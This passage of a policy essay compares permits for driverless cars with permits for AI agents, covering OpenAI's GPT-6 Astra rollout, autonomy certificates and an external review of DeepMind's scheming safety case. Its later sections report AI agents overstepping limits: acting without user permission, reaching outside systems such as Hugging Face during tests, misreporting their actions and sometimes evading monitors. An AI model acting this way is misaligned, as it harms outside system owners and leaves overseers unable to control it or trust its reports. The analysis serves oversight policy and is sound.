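Local governments gained one quick way to narrow a permission. In an emergency, an official can send a company a message marking an area as off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This power covers only sudden, unexpected events. Otherwise, a city receives notice of a deployment but has no right to refuse it.

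Unions object to driverless trucks. The California legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person on board heavy driverless vehicles, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have promised to challenge the new rules in court. Like the truck developers, they have an interest in the outcome, because their members' jobs are at stake. Having a person on board would also make the early trips safer, but a permanent requirement would prevent trucks from ever operating without one, however good their safety record.

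Critics can point to several signs of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. One commissioner who voted for the August 2023 expansion had been a lawyer at Cruise. In the 2026 rules, the DMV dropped fixed deadlines for companies to answer its questions after companies called them unreasonable, and now expects a good-faith answer within a reasonable time. It also dropped a requirement for an exterior light on each car to show emergency crews whether it would stay still. SFMTA says the DMV accepted industry arguments about the light. SFMTA describes a crash where firefighters had to build barriers to protect themselves and the injured because five or six driverless cars had stopped nearby and nobody could quickly tell whether they would move.

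None of this proves regulatory capture. People who understand driverless cars have often worked for the companies that make them, and public comments are supposed to change a draft. One concession to the industry may even have improved the data. Companies used to report every takeover by a test driver, including routine precautions, which could discourage drivers from taking over early. They now report only takeovers that follow a system failure, though this also gives them more say in which takeovers count. The imbalance is clearer in who can take part. SFMTA had two weeks to comment on a long and complex revision and said this was too short to assess it fully, whereas a large company can employ people to track the rules all year.

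When Covington reviewed the rules in May 2026, the Teamsters had threatened to sue and leading state and federal politicians had promised to overturn the rules or cancel their effect, but none had yet acted. Covington thought that some equipment requirements, such as the two-way voice link for emergency crews, might conflict with NHTSA's authority over vehicle design. Federal law prevents a state from keeping a different safety standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard already covers. If NHTSA eventually sets standards for how automated vehicles drive, companies could argue that California may no longer judge the same behaviour. Federal work on such standards was still at an early stage in late 2026.

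### How Britain's scheme differs

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the national government similar powers. It can authorise a vehicle to drive itself in stated locations and circumstances, and can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The safety standard is a little clearer than California's: automated vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This rules out comparing them with an average that includes drunk drivers, though the Act sets no numerical threshold.

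Two other differences are relevant to the problems in San Francisco. Under the Act, a company and its senior managers can commit a crime by withholding or falsifying safety information. Specialist inspectors can also investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, so the government would depend less on a company's own account of a crash. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, whereas San Francisco could only object.

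The British government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, after smaller passenger pilots. Its powers to withdraw an authorisation are well designed on paper, but they are as yet untested against a company with an established business.

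## General-purpose AI agents

California can tell a driverless-taxi company which roads to use because a taxi does much the same job every day. An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions such as browsing websites, editing files or running code. Users can give it almost any task, so the same agent might plan a holiday and rewrite a hospital's booking system on the same day.

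Nobody could list all those tasks in advance. Even developers don't know everything a new model can do, because they discover its capabilities after training rather than specifying them beforehand, as Lee and colleagues point out. But a permit could still limit who may use the agent, which websites and accounts it can reach, and how much it may do without a person's approval.

### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

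OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra mainly according to who was using it. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), the company announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated that highly, and the company had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

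The release began two days later with a limited group of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted cybersecurity users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout with the restricted release of Mythos by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

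Most of these users could not use all of the model's capabilities, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse many cybersecurity requests and relaxes those refusals only for approved users. The table shows the arrangements in late November 2026, according to OpenAI's help page for the programme.

| Access | Examples of intended work | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reviewing and patching code | Standard refusals | Standard | Standard |
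| Daybreak Blue | Analysing malware, responding to incidents | Reduced refusals | Standard | Standard |
| Daybreak Red | Breaking into systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |

This is close to a list of use-context pairs, since each permission depends on the model, the user and the work. Permissions also don't pass automatically to new versions. Blue users get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, but not on its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the successor Critical, which is probably the reason.

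OpenAI had planned to give Blue users access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions after the first testers, but eleven weeks after the release it was still working on this. The delay may reflect proper caution, but the company's September announcement included no criteria for when to extend access, so outsiders can't tell whether it does.

OpenAI expanded other permissions faster. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) amended Astra's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. In November it offered some Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, this time in its main work products and to developers simultaneously, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*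 (2026).

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* provides some evidence from restricted use. It describes a European review that used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. This is a good reason to give defenders access, but it doesn't measure how often approved users misuse a model or how often a model exceeds its instructions.

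OpenAI set the threshold, judged its own safeguards sufficient, and decides who gets access. It also sells the product, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI says that buying a contract does not guarantee access, and it has tightened the conditions for existing users, requiring individuals to have a physical security key by 1 October. Still, OpenAI did not need outside approval, whereas a company that wants to run self-driving cars on more roads in California needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles.

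Business customers can also restrict Astra to approved websites and applications and require a person's approval before consequential actions. OpenAI suggests starting with a limited configuration and expanding it.

### Certificates for autonomy

A permit could also limit how much an agent does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

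| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch, and can switch the agent off |

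"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions and tools in one environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. An outside body would then run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, though renewal could be faster for minor changes.

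The levels are useful because an official can set one without listing tasks. Feng and colleagues also distinguish an agent's autonomy from what it can do. An agent that can only use a calculator might safely run all day unsupervised, while one with access to a company's bank account might need approval for every payment. A permit could therefore name the accounts and tools an agent may use and set a level for each.

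An agent's autonomy level alone is a poor guide to danger, however. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's approval first. If the user approves without checking, the two carry similar risks. Careful approval takes time. An agent that asks 200 times a day, with 30 seconds for each answer, would occupy its user for an hour and forty minutes, and many users would stop reading the requests.

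Their suggested test could also fail to distinguish an agent designed to ask for help from one that is bad at the work. Testers first let the agent work alone, then increase the user's involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. The involvement it needed determines its level. An agent that deletes the wrong files without asking might therefore get a low rating because it can't finish its tasks alone.

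Under Feng and colleagues' plan, which is still a proposal, a government agency, a nonprofit or a company other than the developer would make the decision. The developer would still choose which level to apply for.

### When a safety case stops being valid

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The argument is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

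*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review by six outside reviewers that took about four person-months. It praises the safety case as unusually explicit but finds its scope unclear. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It didn't specify whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory, or how bad harm had to be to count as severe. Without those details, nobody could write down the use-context pair the argument was supposed to support.

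The reviewers also wanted a safety case to state how long it remains valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Google DeepMind's practice was to assume that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, any model developed before the next regular test would stay below the danger level too. This concerned the reviewers because the safety case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers deliberately improve some of them, such as a model's understanding of its own situation, to make a more useful product. A clear trigger might be a new version passing a test that the old one failed, at which point the safety case and the wider permissions would lapse.

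Their objection to the argument's first step bears on what a permit should limit. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed 8.5 million computers and cost more than $2 billion in Britain alone. Privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause this, without any stealth. Barrett and colleagues also cite a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code, but that loss is below their own $1 billion threshold for a severe loss. The CrowdStrike case is enough to show that an agent's access may matter more than its cunning.

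Google DeepMind may have some of the missing details, since the reviewers had little contact with the company. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. Either way, the developer made the decision, and the reviewers could not change it. Four person-months of work would take six full-time people about three weeks, which would fit within the eleven weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But those three weeks cover only one round of comments, without time for the developer to reply or for the reviewers to check the replies.

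### Contexts that nobody can check

A delivery robot can use satellite positioning to check that it is still in the suburb where it is allowed to operate. An agent asked to look for weaknesses in a network often has only the user's word that they own it. The task and the commands may be the same whether the user is the owner or a thief.

OpenAI therefore checks the person more than the context. It told TechRadar (*OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*) that it controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and "legal attestations", which are promises. OpenAI's help page states that users are responsible for staying within the approved scope. The expanded programme also lets partner companies build the models into services for their own clients, so OpenAI has to rely partly on the partners to know what those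 clients are doing.

Software can enforce some limits on an agent, such as a list of approved websites, which works much like a boundary on a map. But two permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read incoming email and make payments might pay a forged invoice. Someone has to assess the permissions together, as the 737 MAX reviewers wanted for changes to an aircraft.

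Refusals are less dependable than boundaries. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cybersecurity rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a person who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance should be lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses other filters and monitors accounts for abuse. OpenAI can also close an account, so withdrawing a person's permission is easier than enforcing it on every request.

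That works only while the model runs on the developer's own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. A pilot is worthwhile only if someone can stop it in time, and no one can recall every copy of published weights. A regulator would therefore have to make the main decision about such models before publication, as supporters of prior guarantees want.

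Copied models also weaken the permits on other models. According to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers use freely available models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is strong if those models are nearly as capable as the restricted ones, but if they are far behind, restricting the best model still keeps valuable capabilities from attackers.

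### Agents that exceed their permissions

Any permit for an agent depends on the agent keeping to it. An agent may cross a boundary because doing so helps to complete the task, whereas a robot may cross one because it misjudges its position.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in tests the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe. It was also less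 honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done. If an agent misreports its actions, a regulator would be basing the next permission on an inaccurate record.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and persisting when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at persisting but worse at staying within limits. 25 days earlier, OpenAI had reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Good behaviour in one version was therefore weak evidence about the next, as with Waymo's school-bus fault.

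The tests behind the favourable report could also have missed rare failures. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal tasks, monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if they had never flagged Astra, by the rule of three the true rate could have been as high as one in 18,000 tasks, or about 56 cases a day for a service that handles a million tasks daily.

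OpenAI adds a second layer by monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions and stopping what looks unauthorised. But it reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these were mostly adversarial tests, and that the model broke safety restrictions less often overall. A regulator could still hesitate to rely mainly on monitoring to enforce a permit.

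### Whether testing needs its own permit

London and Danks begin with laboratory testing because it is supposed to keep the public out of danger. In 2026, however, agents from several AI laboratories reached outside systems during tests. The best-known case came in July. According to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI later disclosed several other incidents. Early testing therefore exposed the people who ran the affected systems to risks they had not agreed to.

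OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, safeguards were weaker in the laboratory than on the released products. Dynamic certification takes the opposite approach, starting with tight controls and relaxing them later.

Supporters of prior guarantees can reasonably conclude that a developer should have to show its test environment is secure before testing begins. OpenAI has voluntarily moved in that direction. After the incident, it paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August while it improved isolation and monitoring. It now also requires new models to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether they behave as their developers intend, before staff may use them.

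Supporters of staged testing can point to GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests found the fault before any customer had the model, and OpenAI called off the launch the day before its annual developer conference. Stopping before release also avoided the difficulty seen with Makena, where a company fought to keep selling its product.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is good evidence that a developer can refuse to release its own model, but it doesn't resolve the concern about testing. OpenAI planned to keep the model's base for further training and investigate the causes of its behaviour, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Shelving the model protected customers, but anyone a test might affect still depended on the security of OpenAI's laboratory.

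For agents like these, the first entry on a list of permitted use-context pairs should therefore be the test environment, and somebody other than the developer should approve it. This approval guarantees less than a proof that the agent is safe, but an inspector can check that a computer has no internet connection without predicting what the agent will do. Testing in complete isolation shows little about how an agent behaves with real websites and accounts, so testers can start with imitations, then open real connections one at a time under close supervision. Once they open real connections, outsiders bear some of the risk, however well the agent behaved in isolation.
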